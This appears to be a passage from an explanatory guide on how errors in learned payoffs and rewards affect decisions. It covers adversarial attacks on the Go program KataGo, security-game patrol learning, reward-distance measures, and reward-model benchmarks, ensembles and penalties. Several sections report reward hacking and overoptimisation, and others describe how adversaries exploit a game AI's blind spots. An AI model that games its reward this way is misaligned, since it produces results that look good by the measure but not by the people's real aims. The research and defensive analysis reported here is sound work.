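In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network. They then trained adversaries specifically against each defended program.

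| Defence | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made attack positions (KataGo's May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against adversaries | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Defending against a known attack was fairly easy. After nine rounds of training, the program lost only a few per cent of games to adversaries it had already faced. But a new adversary, trained from a different starting point with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, won 81% of games at 512 visits. The defence still made attacks harder, since this adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

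Most of the successful attacks still used rings, with differences in their size, position or the stones inside them. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, but the programs didn't generalise from one to another. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on KataGo's December 2023 network that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

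The transformer also lost games, so this weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spots rarely exposes them. They suggest training against many more attacks, but finding each one takes a lot of computation. In their nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defences.

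A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers has done better on one test. Ju, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained such a network on human games. They played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained rings. The adversary won 23.91% of games against the mixed network and 70.44% against a purely convolutional one. This shows that the mixed network judges rings better, but not how it would do against an adversary trained to beat it, which is the test that the other defences failed.

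KataGo's developers have continued to correct individual misjudgements. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes training on blind spots as still under way through 2025.

Other researchers have changed how programs choose their training opponents. *GARIP* (2026) trains a program against a moving average of its past play, then trains a new opponent to exploit that program. In tests on Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex, the averaging helped when ordinary self-play kept cycling between strategies, but when it didn't cycle, ordinary self-play produced the programs that were hardest to exploit.

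Training against a varied population of opponents also helps. In experiments outside Go, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained with PSRO or in a league of opponents were generally harder to exploit than an agent trained in a single-player setting. A newly trained exploiter still learned to beat every one of these agents more than half the time.

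## Testing whether an estimate is good enough for the decision

An estimate is good enough if the decision based on it has low regret, and its average error can be a poor predictor of that regret. For example, the Go program KataGo estimated values accurately in the positions that self-play usually reached, but opponents beat it by steering the game into other positions.

### Accuracy and regret

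*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with three targets and one patrol. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on any target, so the defender wants the attacked target to have as much coverage as possible. The attacker values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, gets nothing from a failed attack, and picks the target with the highest expected gain. The defender's best plan is to cover each of the first two targets half the time.

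| Estimate of the attacker's values | Largest error | Coverage chosen | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 (correct) | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.26 | 0.63 |

The estimate in the last row is twice as accurate as the one above it but leads to a worse plan, because it moves patrols to a target that the attacker doesn't want. When patrols cover the first two targets evenly, all three targets are worth 0.2 to the attacker, so the table uses the usual assumption that an indifferent attacker picks the target the defender prefers. The losses would be the same without that tie, for instance if the third target were really worth 0.19.

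The less accurate estimate works only for this decision. With two patrols, the best coverage is 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, and the expected loss is 0.25. A defender who thinks the third target is worthless would always guard the first two, so the attacker would hit the third and the loss would be 1. With the more accurate estimate, the loss would be 0.32.

Perrault and colleagues also prove that estimates with the same error can lead to different losses. If the attacker values two targets at 0.6 and 0.4, and the defender again loses 1 at either, estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 lead to a loss of 0.7, while equally inaccurate estimates of 0.5 and 0.5 lead to a loss of 0.5. In a zero-sum game with the same values, the first pair of estimates leads to the smaller loss, 0.28 compared with 0.30.

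### Training an estimate on the decision's payoff

Analysts usually use data on attacks in two stages. They fit a model that predicts attacks as well as possible, then compute the best patrols against it. They often measure the fit by *cross-entropy*, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the target that was actually attacked. Lower cross-entropy means a better fit, but an error on an unimportant target counts as much as an error on an important one.

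Perrault and colleagues instead train the model on the payoff of the resulting patrols. Their main application is poaching, where rangers find snares in some parts of a park and have to plan patrols for the rest. The training repeats four steps:

1. A neural network predicts how attractive each target is from features such as animal counts and distance to the park's edge.
2. An optimiser finds the best coverage under those predictions.
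3. The program estimates what that coverage would have earned against the recorded attackers.
4. The program adjusts the network in the direction that raises this payoff.

The third step is difficult because the data show only how attackers responded to past patrols. Perrault and colleagues use a version of quantal response. The probability of an attack on target i is proportional to exp(w·pᵢ + φᵢ), where pᵢ is the coverage, φᵢ is the attractiveness, and w is a negative number that measures how strongly patrols deter attackers. Suppose w = −4, rangers have guarded each of two areas half the time, and 75% of attacks hit the first. Since coverage was equal, the difference in attractiveness is log 3 = 1.10. If the rangers change the coverage to 0.7 and 0.3, the difference in exponents becomes −4 × 0.4 + 1.10 = −0.50, so the first area should get about 38% of attacks.

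The fourth step requires knowing how the best coverage shifts when a prediction changes. The program calculates this from a quadratic approximation of the defender's problem around the best coverage.

The method was tested on data from an earlier experiment in which people chose targets to attack. The data covered 44 games with 8 targets and 44 with 24, with 30 to 45 attacks per game. Models trained on the defender's payoff predicted attacks less accurately than two-stage models, with 2% to 20% higher cross-entropy, but led to better patrols. Across different numbers of attacks per training game, their largest advantage in defender payoff was 28% with 8 targets and 66% with 24. The improvement was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with 8. In simulations, the models made smaller errors on the targets that mattered most to the defender and larger errors elsewhere.

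However, nobody played against the new patrols. The researchers calculated the payoffs from attractiveness values they had fitted to people's choices with the same kind of response model, so the results don't show how people would react if that model were wrong.

The advantage also depends on the amount of data. In simulations, the two-stage method caught up as the number of games or attacks grew, and it did better when targets had few features. With enough data, it learns the whole attacker model accurately, so it no longer matters which errors training penalizes most. In the experiment with people, there wasn't enough data for the two-stage method to catch up, but with 8 targets it did better when there were fewer than 10 training games.

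### Predictions for patrols nobody has tried

Good predictions can also lead to bad patrols if the data come from too few patrol plans. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, explain this with *probably approximately correct* learning, a theory of how much data a learner needs. With enough data, the fitted model's average loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within α of the lowest possible for a model of its type. But that average is over plans and attacks drawn from the same distribution as the data, and the optimiser may choose a plan unlike any of those.

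For example, suppose rangers have always guarded one area 60% of the time and another 40%, and attacks have split evenly. A model with w = −4 and a difference in attractiveness of 0.8 fits this as well as one with w = −10 and a difference of 2, so finding more snares under this plan can't show which model is right. If the rangers start guarding each area 50% of the time, the first model predicts that 69% of attacks will hit the first area, and the second predicts 88%.

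Sinha and colleagues conclude that the data need to include responses to a variety of plans, not just many attacks against a few plans. Perrault and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by giving every method the correct w, but acknowledge that a defender would have to vary the patrols to learn w.

The amount of data needed also depends on how much the model assumes. For the response model above, Sinha and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed grows in proportion to T log T, where T is the number of targets. A more flexible model, which assumes only that attackers respond gradually to changes in coverage, needs more data, but it predicted poaching in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park better than the existing models.

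### Distances between reward functions

An engineer can test a learned reward by training an agent on it and judging the agent's behaviour. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward. A good result can also be misleading. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) consider a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option.

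Their alternative, *EPIC*, compares a learned reward directly with the true one. It first removes potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s') with

R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S') ],

where S, S' and A are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which also removes differences of scale. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

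In an example of the first step, a robot can stay in a room or move between a hall and a kitchen. It earns 1 for going from the hall to the kitchen, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The shaped reward uses a potential of 2 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, and the averages weight both rooms equally.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after EPIC's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
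| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −2 | 0.125 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | −1 | −0.125 |

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze. Rewards learned from numerical labels and from comparisons had distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward. Agents trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two rewards from inverse reinforcement learning had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them scored −27 and −31. The distances also separated the good rewards from the bad ones in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

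The result depends on which transitions the engineer compares. To show this, the researchers built a reward that matched the true one except near a spot behind the wall, where it was higher than at the real goal. Random movement rarely reached that spot, so the EPIC distance was only 0.017, lower than for any of the learned rewards, but an agent trained on this reward scored −30. When the researchers added transitions from an expert who could get round the wall, the distance rose to 0.40.

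### Regret bounds from STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define the family of distances that Skalse and Abate used to measure errors in inverse reinforcement learning. The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove shaping and any shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the expected reward unchanged. One way is to fix a policy, such as random movement, estimate its value function V under the reward, and replace the reward with E[ R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S') ]. The average is over the next states that the environment actually produces.
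2. Divide the result by its overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For the robot in the hall and kitchen, the first step gives the same four numbers as EPIC's. The methods differ when an action's result is uncertain, because EPIC's first step doesn't remove shifts of reward between possible next states.

STARC distances limit regret from above and below. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected total reward under the true reward and the learned one, and let D₁ be the difference in J₁ between the best and worst policies. If a change from policy π₁ to π₂ doesn't lower J₂, then

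J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × D₁ × distance.

At least one such change also loses L × D₁ × distance or more. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the two rewards. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small.

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has neither bound. Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on regret for optimal policies, and *STARC* extends it to other policies, but the limit is proportional to the numerical size of the true reward instead of D₁. Suppose the true and learned rewards both give 1,000 for an impossible move, such as passing through a wall, but give much smaller rewards of opposite sign for possible moves. The EPIC distance can then be close to zero even though an agent trained on the learned reward would do as badly as possible. EPIC also lacks the lower bound, because some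 pairs of rewards rank all policies identically in every environment but have a positive EPIC distance.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The distance is harder to calculate in larger environments, where engineers have to estimate it from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimate for two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order, but errors of this size make the regret bound useless in practice.

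Both measures also require a true reward for comparison, which engineers rarely have outside benchmarks. A trusted substitute can help. If a learned reward is 0.05 from the substitute and the substitute is at most 0.1 from the true reward, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true reward. But checking that 0.1 limit requires information about the true reward. EPIC also needs broad coverage of transitions, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this means evaluating a learned reward outside its training data, where it may be inaccurate. STARC needs samples from the environment where the agent will work, and turning its distance into a limit on regret also requires knowing U.

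### Benchmarks for reward models

Engineers usually test reward models for language models on a *benchmark*, a set of prompts with responses that people or programs have already judged. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it scores the best response highest. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, and checked whether a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts how useful the model is.

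In best-of-n sampling, benchmark scores predicted performance well. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the response that the reward model picked from 16 candidates. The scores were less reliable for reinforcement learning. In tests with 17 reward models, low scores were some indication of poor results, but reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models did much worse because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

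Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. In a simple model of training, each response gets a push proportional to

its probability × (its score − the average score).

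If the policy's usual responses all get nearly the same score, each update is small and learning is slow, even if the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues built such a reward model and compared it with less accurate ones that separated the responses more clearly. The less accurate models raised the true reward faster. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation comes from only a handful of reward models, one of them designed to make the policy learn slowly, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the gains from inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

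The same formula shows why some errors help. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.82. The push is 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 for the mediocre response and 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018 for the best one, so training can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 prevents this.

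In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long, and use the result to design a new accuracy score. This score ignores a ranking mistake if all the rejected responses score below the policy's current average, since training won't favour them anyway. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new score usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Like Razin and colleagues, they used another reward model as the true reward, so errors that both models share would not show up.

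Other researchers report much stronger correlations for more specialised tests. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons for their judgements. On one benchmark, accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the trained policy, while a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.95. The accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, which left little variation for predicting policy quality. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its benchmark predicts policy quality better than others do. In each case, the researchers who proposed the test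 also chose the tasks for judging the policies, so an engineer with different tasks can't assume the correlation will be as high.

Even the quality of the trained policy can be too coarse a measure. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a robot trained on a reward model that scores images. The robot's success rate rose during training, but so did the rate of one kind of failure. Training the intended policy briefly and counting each important kind of failure separately is therefore a better test than using a benchmark score alone.

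### Sensitivity analysis for one decision

When a decision depends on only a few payoffs, an analyst can test it without knowing the true ones:

1. Give each payoff a plausible range, based on repeated questions, different elicitation methods or sampling error. The range should allow for bias as well as noise.
2. Move one payoff at a time through its range and find where the best option changes.
3. Calculate the regret of the original choice at the worst point in the range.
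4. Repeat the calculation with all the payoffs moved together.
5. Collect more data first on the payoffs that cause the most regret.

For example, a patient may have to choose between surgery and a drug. The utilities come from standard gambles, with death at 0 and full recovery at 100.

| Outcome | Utility | Plausible range | Chance with surgery | Chance with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 100 | fixed | 60% | 20% |
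| Mild pain | 75 | 65 to 85 | 10% | 70% |
| Numbness | 70 | 30 to 90 | 5% | 0% |
| Severe pain | 40 | 10 to 60 | 20% | 10% |
| Death | 0 | fixed | 5% | 0% |

Surgery has an expected utility of 79 and the drug 76.5, so the patient should choose surgery. The next table shows what happens when one utility changes and the others stay at their estimates.

| Utility | Where the drug becomes better | Largest regret from choosing surgery |
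|---|---|---|
| Mild pain | Above 79.2 | 3.5 |
| Severe pain | Below 15 | 0.5 |
| Numbness | Nowhere in the range | 0 |

The analyst should ask about mild pain first, even though its range is the narrowest, because the two treatments differ by 60 percentage points in how often they lead to it, compared with 5 points for numbness.

The same numbers can be used to calculate the most that another question could be worth. If the utility of mild pain is equally likely to be 65, 75 or 85, learning it exactly would change the choice one time in three and avoid a loss of 3.5 each time it did, or 1.17 on average. If the utility of severe pain is equally likely to be 10, 40 or 60, learning it exactly would avoid an average loss of only 0.17. A real answer still contains some error, so it is worth less than these amounts.

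Changing one payoff at a time can make a decision look safer than it is. If the payoffs are really 85 for mild pain, 10 for severe pain and 30 for numbness, the regret from choosing surgery is 8.5. If more questions narrow the range for mild pain to between 72 and 78, mild pain can no longer change the choice by itself, and the worst combined regret falls to 4.3. Severe pain then contributes the most to that regret, so the next question should be about severe pain.

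In a game, the analyst also has to recalculate the other player's response at each point. The inspector who overestimated the fine by 0.1 chose an inspection rate only about 0.4 percentage points below the best one, but the regret was about 8. A more precise estimate of the fine wouldn't reliably remove that regret, so the inspector would do better to inspect slightly more often.

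## Choosing a decision rule that tolerates payoff errors

More questions and data narrow the range of possible payoffs, but payoffs within that range may still favour different options. The decision-maker then needs a rule for choosing without knowing which payoffs are right.

### Three rules and one table

Suppose a firm has two sets of payoff estimates and gives the first an 80% chance of being right.

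| Option | Payoff if the first set is right | Payoff if the second set is right | Average payoff | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Expected utility* picks the option with the highest average payoff, which is A. *Maximin* picks the option whose lowest payoff is highest, which is C. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret, or shortfall from the best option, is smallest. This is B, which falls 3 short if the first set is right and 1 short if the second is.

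Expected utility uses all the information in the table and earns the most on average if the probabilities are right. It needs only the average of each uncertain payoff. The probabilities can often be rough. A has the highest average when the probability of the first set is above 4/7, B when it is between 1/3 and 4/7, and C when it is below 1/3, so a firm that can't decide between 0.6 and 0.9 would choose A either way. But if the firm uses 0.8 when the evidence supports 0.4, it will choose A, which is worth 4 on average, over B, which is worth 5.2.

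Maximin needs no probabilities and guarantees the firm 5. That suits a firm that would go bankrupt below 5, or one whose opponent can bring about the worse case. But maximin ignores everything except the worst case, so it would still pick C if A paid 1,000 under the first set. It also responds to payoffs that the firm can't influence. If the firm received an extra 10 under the second set whatever it chose, the lowest payoffs would be 10, 7 and 5, and maximin would switch to A. The other two rules would choose the same option as before, because the extra 10 is the same for every option.

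Minimax regret also needs no probabilities. It selects B, which limits the firm's loss from choosing the wrong option to 3. If the firm can randomise, choosing A with probability 2/7 and B otherwise lowers the largest average regret to 2.14. However, adding an option that the firm rejects can change its choice. Suppose the firm adds an option D that pays 0 under the first set and 12 under the second. The largest regrets are then 12 for A, 8 for B, 7 for C and 10 for D, so the firm switches from B to C.

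All three rules compare payoffs across the two sets, so both sets must use the same unit. If the second set came from a different elicitation method with a unit one tenth as large, the payoffs in that set would be recorded as 0, 40 and 50. Expected utility and minimax regret would then pick C, and maximin would pick B.

### Pessimistic estimates of learned rewards

A reward model's estimates are more reliable for some responses than for others. A pessimistic rule scores each response near the low end of its plausible range. Suppose annotators compare each of two answers with the same reference answer, whose reward is set to 0. The first answer wins 300 of 400 comparisons, which gives an estimated reward of 1.10 with a standard error of 0.12. The second wins 9 of 10, which gives 2.20 with a standard error of 1.05. A rule that maximises estimated reward picks the second answer. Subtracting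 two standard errors leaves 0.87 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so the pessimistic rule picks the first.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this idea for rewards fitted by maximum likelihood. Their pessimistic method takes all the rewards that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best fit, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward among them. They prove that maximising the best-fitting reward can fail in cases where the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks at a nearly optimal rate. This can happen even when the best fit is a good estimate, because the failure comes from choosing the highest score, as with the optimiser's curse.

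The guarantee requires *coverage*, meaning that the data must contain enough information about the responses a good policy would give. If nobody has compared the best answer with anything, its reward could be very low, and a pessimistic policy will avoid it. Pessimism also only protects against errors that the range allows for. If annotators consistently approve of confident mistakes, collecting more of their comparisons narrows the range around the wrong reward.

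### Reward-model ensembles

Large neural networks don't come with standard errors, so engineers often train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two ways to use such an *ensemble*, both from work by Coste and colleagues. One takes the average score and subtracts a penalty for variance, and the other uses the lowest score. Suppose three models score one answer 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and another 0.6, 3.0 and 4.5. The second answer has the higher average, 2.7 compared with 2.0, but the lowest-score rule favors the first, 1.8 compared with 0.6. A method that takes less computation averages the weights of the networks to make a single reward model.

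Averaging reduces only the errors that the models don't share. If each score has an error variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over k models is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6, but a hundred reduce it only to 0.505. Even an unlimited number would be no better than two models with independent errors. Taking the lowest score doesn't help with shared errors either. If every model overrates long answers by 1, the lowest score is also too high by 1, and the models' agreement makes it look reliable.

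*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments that support both parts of this account. Ensembles often reduce overoptimisation, especially if their members differ before engineers fine-tune them as reward models. But models with related data, architectures and preference labels can share the errors that optimisation finds. The paper also distinguishes shared errors that affect the policy's choice from those that don't. Adding 3 to the score of every answer to a prompt is harmless, because the policy chooses between answers to the same prompt. But adding 3 only to the scores of answers with a confident tone changes the choice, and averaging the models' scores doesn't remove that error.

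*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* likewise concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it unless they have extra information about responses unlike the training data. On such responses, all the members may make the same extrapolation error. An engineer can check for this by having people judge responses to which the members give high and nearly identical scores.

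### Divergence budgets set by the amount of data

A third remedy is a divergence budget K, and the bound that Aouad and colleagues proved suggests how large it should be. With M comparisons and a share p of admissible responses, increasing K beyond

K = log(1 + 2pM)

cannot raise the bound on the gain. In the earlier example with 300,000 comparisons, this limit was 6.4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,640 responses. Engineers don't know p exactly, and the limit would fall to 4.1 if p were 0.0001 instead of 0.001.

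This is an upper limit on the useful budget, and the best budget may be smaller. Aouad and colleagues located each peak with the gold model, so their experiments did not test the formula as a rule for when to stop. An engineer still has to judge samples at several values of K and choose the value that gives the highest quality.

A budget also restricts a policy change towards better answers as much as an equally large change towards answers that the reward model overrates. It gives little protection from heavy-tailed errors.

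### Planning for the worst case by adding a penalty

Engineers usually enforce a divergence limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward, a technique called *regularisation*. Subtracting this penalty can be mathematically equivalent to planning for errors in the reward.

Let r̂(a) be the estimated reward for action a, δ(a) the amount by which it is too high, and π(a) the probability that the policy chooses a. Suppose the errors can take any values in a set D. The policy's worst-case reward is

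min over δ in D of Σ π(a)(r̂(a) − δ(a)) = Σ π(a)r̂(a) − Ω(π),

where Ω(π) is the maximum of Σ π(a)δ(a) over all δ in D. Planning for the worst case is therefore the same as maximising the estimated reward minus the penalty Ω. The shape of D determines the penalty:

- If each error can be as large as ε independently of the others, Ω = ε for every policy. The worst case falls by the same amount whatever the policy does, so caution changes nothing.
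- If the squares of the errors add up to at most α², Ω = α√(Σ π(a)²). This penalty is smaller for policies that spread their choices. With estimated rewards of 1 and 0.8 and α = 0.5, the best policy chooses the first action about 65% of the time instead of always.
- If the average of exp(δ/τ) under a reference policy μ is at most 1, Ω = τ·KL(π‖μ), the usual divergence penalty.

The last case follows from the inequality behind the divergence bound. With f = δ/τ, it gives

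Σ π(a)δ(a) ≤ τ·KL(π‖μ) + τ log E_μ[exp(δ/τ)].

The last term is at most zero for every δ in D, so the average error is at most τ·KL(π‖μ). The error δ(a) = τ log(π(a)/μ(a)) is in D and reaches this limit. A divergence penalty therefore allows for larger overestimates on actions that the reference policy rarely takes. The penalty is 2.3τ for always giving a response with a reference probability of 1 in 10, and 6.9τ for one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. It offers little protection if the reward model also overrates common responses.

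*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) proves that the equivalence extends to games with several players and many steps. It covers penalties based on distances, entropy and KL divergence, although for the last two the range of possible payoffs depends on the players' strategies. An existing program that solves games with such penalties can therefore find strategies that are robust to the corresponding payoff errors.

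### Bayesian, ex post and robust equilibria

In a game, a player must also consider how the other players handle uncertain payoffs. In the inspection game, suppose the fine costs the worker either 2 or 4, with equal probability. The worker is indifferent between cheating and not cheating at an inspection rate of 1/3 if the fine costs 2, and at a rate of 1/5 if it costs 4.

In John Harsanyi's *Bayesian games*, introduced in 1967, each player has a *type* that determines their payoffs. Players know their own types and assign probabilities to the others' types. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type maximises its expected payoff given the other players' strategies. If only the worker knows what the fine costs them, the inspector inspects a third of the time. A worker for whom the fine costs 4 is always honest, and one for whom it costs 2 cheats 20% of the time. Overall, the worker cheats 10%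 of the time, which makes the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and the inspector's average payoff is −1.

Averaging the payoffs before solving the game gives a worse answer. With an average cost of 3, the inspection rate would be 1/4. A worker with a cost of 2 would then always cheat, and the inspector's average payoff would be −4. Unlike a single decision-maker, a player can't simply replace another player's uncertain payoff with its average.

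A Bayesian game with finitely many players, types and actions always has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one, but specifying the game is difficult. The standard model assumes that the players agree on the initial probabilities and that these are common knowledge, and the email game shows how much the outcome can depend on what players believe about each other's beliefs.

An *ex post equilibrium* requires no probabilities over the possible payoffs, because no player would want to change strategy after learning the true ones, whatever they are. A strict equilibrium, such as both friends going to Bach, meets this condition if the possible errors are small enough. But many games have no ex post equilibrium, including the inspection game, where the inspection rate would have to be both 1/3 and 1/5.

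Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed a weaker condition in 2006. In their *robust-optimisation equilibrium*, each player maximises their own worst-case average payoff, given the others' strategies. If nobody knows what the fine will cost, for example, a worker plans for the worst case, 4. Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game with a bounded set of possible payoffs, though it may again require mixed strategies.

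| Solution | What the players know or assume | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian equilibrium | The worker knows the cost, and the inspector gives 2 and 4 equal probability | 1/3 |
| Ex post equilibrium | The strategies must work at either cost | None exists |
| Robust-optimisation equilibrium | Neither knows the cost, and both plan for their own worst case | 1/5 |

The robust equilibrium has the lower inspection rate because it relies on the worker's caution. If the worker learns that the fine costs only 2, they will always cheat, and the inspector's payoff falls to −8.2. This rule protects players from errors in their own payoffs, but an inspector who doubts that the worker is equally cautious needs a different model.

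### Why caution makes zero-sum games hard

Computers can solve ordinary two-player zero-sum games efficiently with linear programming. McMahan and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when both players plan for their own worst case. The zero-sum game below illustrates why. Each cell gives the range of the row player's possible payoffs, and the column player always gets the negative of the true payoff.

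| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Bach** | −7 to 8 | −10 to 10 |
| **Row: Stravinsky** | −10 to 10 | −8 to 7 |

If both choose Bach, the row player plans for −7 and the column player for −8. If both choose Stravinsky, they plan for −8 and −7. Otherwise, both plan for −10. Adding 10 to these numbers gives the payoffs of the concert game, in which both friends want to meet. Each player now acts on a different payoff table, so the game they are effectively playing is no longer zero-sum.

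McMahan and colleagues use this construction to encode any two-player game as a zero-sum game with uncertain payoffs. Finding a robust equilibrium is therefore *PPAD-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for such problems. The result holds even when the game has a single step and each cell has its own range.

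The difficulty disappears if each player's worst-case penalty splits into one part that depends only on their own strategy and another that depends only on the opponent's. A player can't affect the second part, so it doesn't change which strategy is best for them. The remaining game is zero-sum, and McMahan and colleagues prove that programs can solve it in a reasonable time if they can compute suitable penalties efficiently. In the simplest case, every cell can be wrong by up to ε. Both players' worst-case payoffs then fall by ε everywhere, so the original equilibrium strategies remain correct.

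### Risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium

Quantal response makes strategies change gradually with payoffs, but a player who uses it may still rely too much on the others doing their part. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study an equilibrium in which players respond noisily and also dislike uncertainty about what others will do. One measure of an action's value to such a player is

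−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θu)],

where the average is over the others' actions and θ sets the degree of risk aversion. Near θ = 0, this is the average payoff. As θ grows, it approaches the lowest one.

In their stag hunt, hunting hare always yields 2, while hunting stag yields 4 if the partner joins in and 0 otherwise. If the partner hunts stag 80% of the time, hunting stag yields 3.2 on average. Its risk-adjusted value is 3.06 with θ = 0.1 and 1.54 with θ = 1, so the more cautious hunter prefers hare. The formula is another form of worst-case planning with a penalty. The hunter with θ = 1 acts as if the partner might hunt stag only about 7% of the time.

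Gonzales and colleagues prove that these equilibrium strategies change by at most a constant times the largest change in the estimated payoffs. A rule that selects a Nash equilibrium has no such limit. Suppose two players get 1 each for meeting at one place, α each for meeting at another, and nothing if they don't meet. A program that picks the better meeting place switches from the first to the second when α rises from 0.99 to 1.01. The guarantee assumes the equilibrium is unique, which requires enough noise and risk aversion. The earlier stag hunt with λ = 5 had more than one quantal response equilibrium.

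They tested the method in a stag hunt on a grid and in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. In the stag hunt, the least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 together, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20. When a partner sometimes took a fixed action instead of following its policy, the hare hunters kept most of their earnings and the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But a stag-hunting pair that lost 60% of its earnings would still have about 24, more than a hare-hunting pair that lost nothing.

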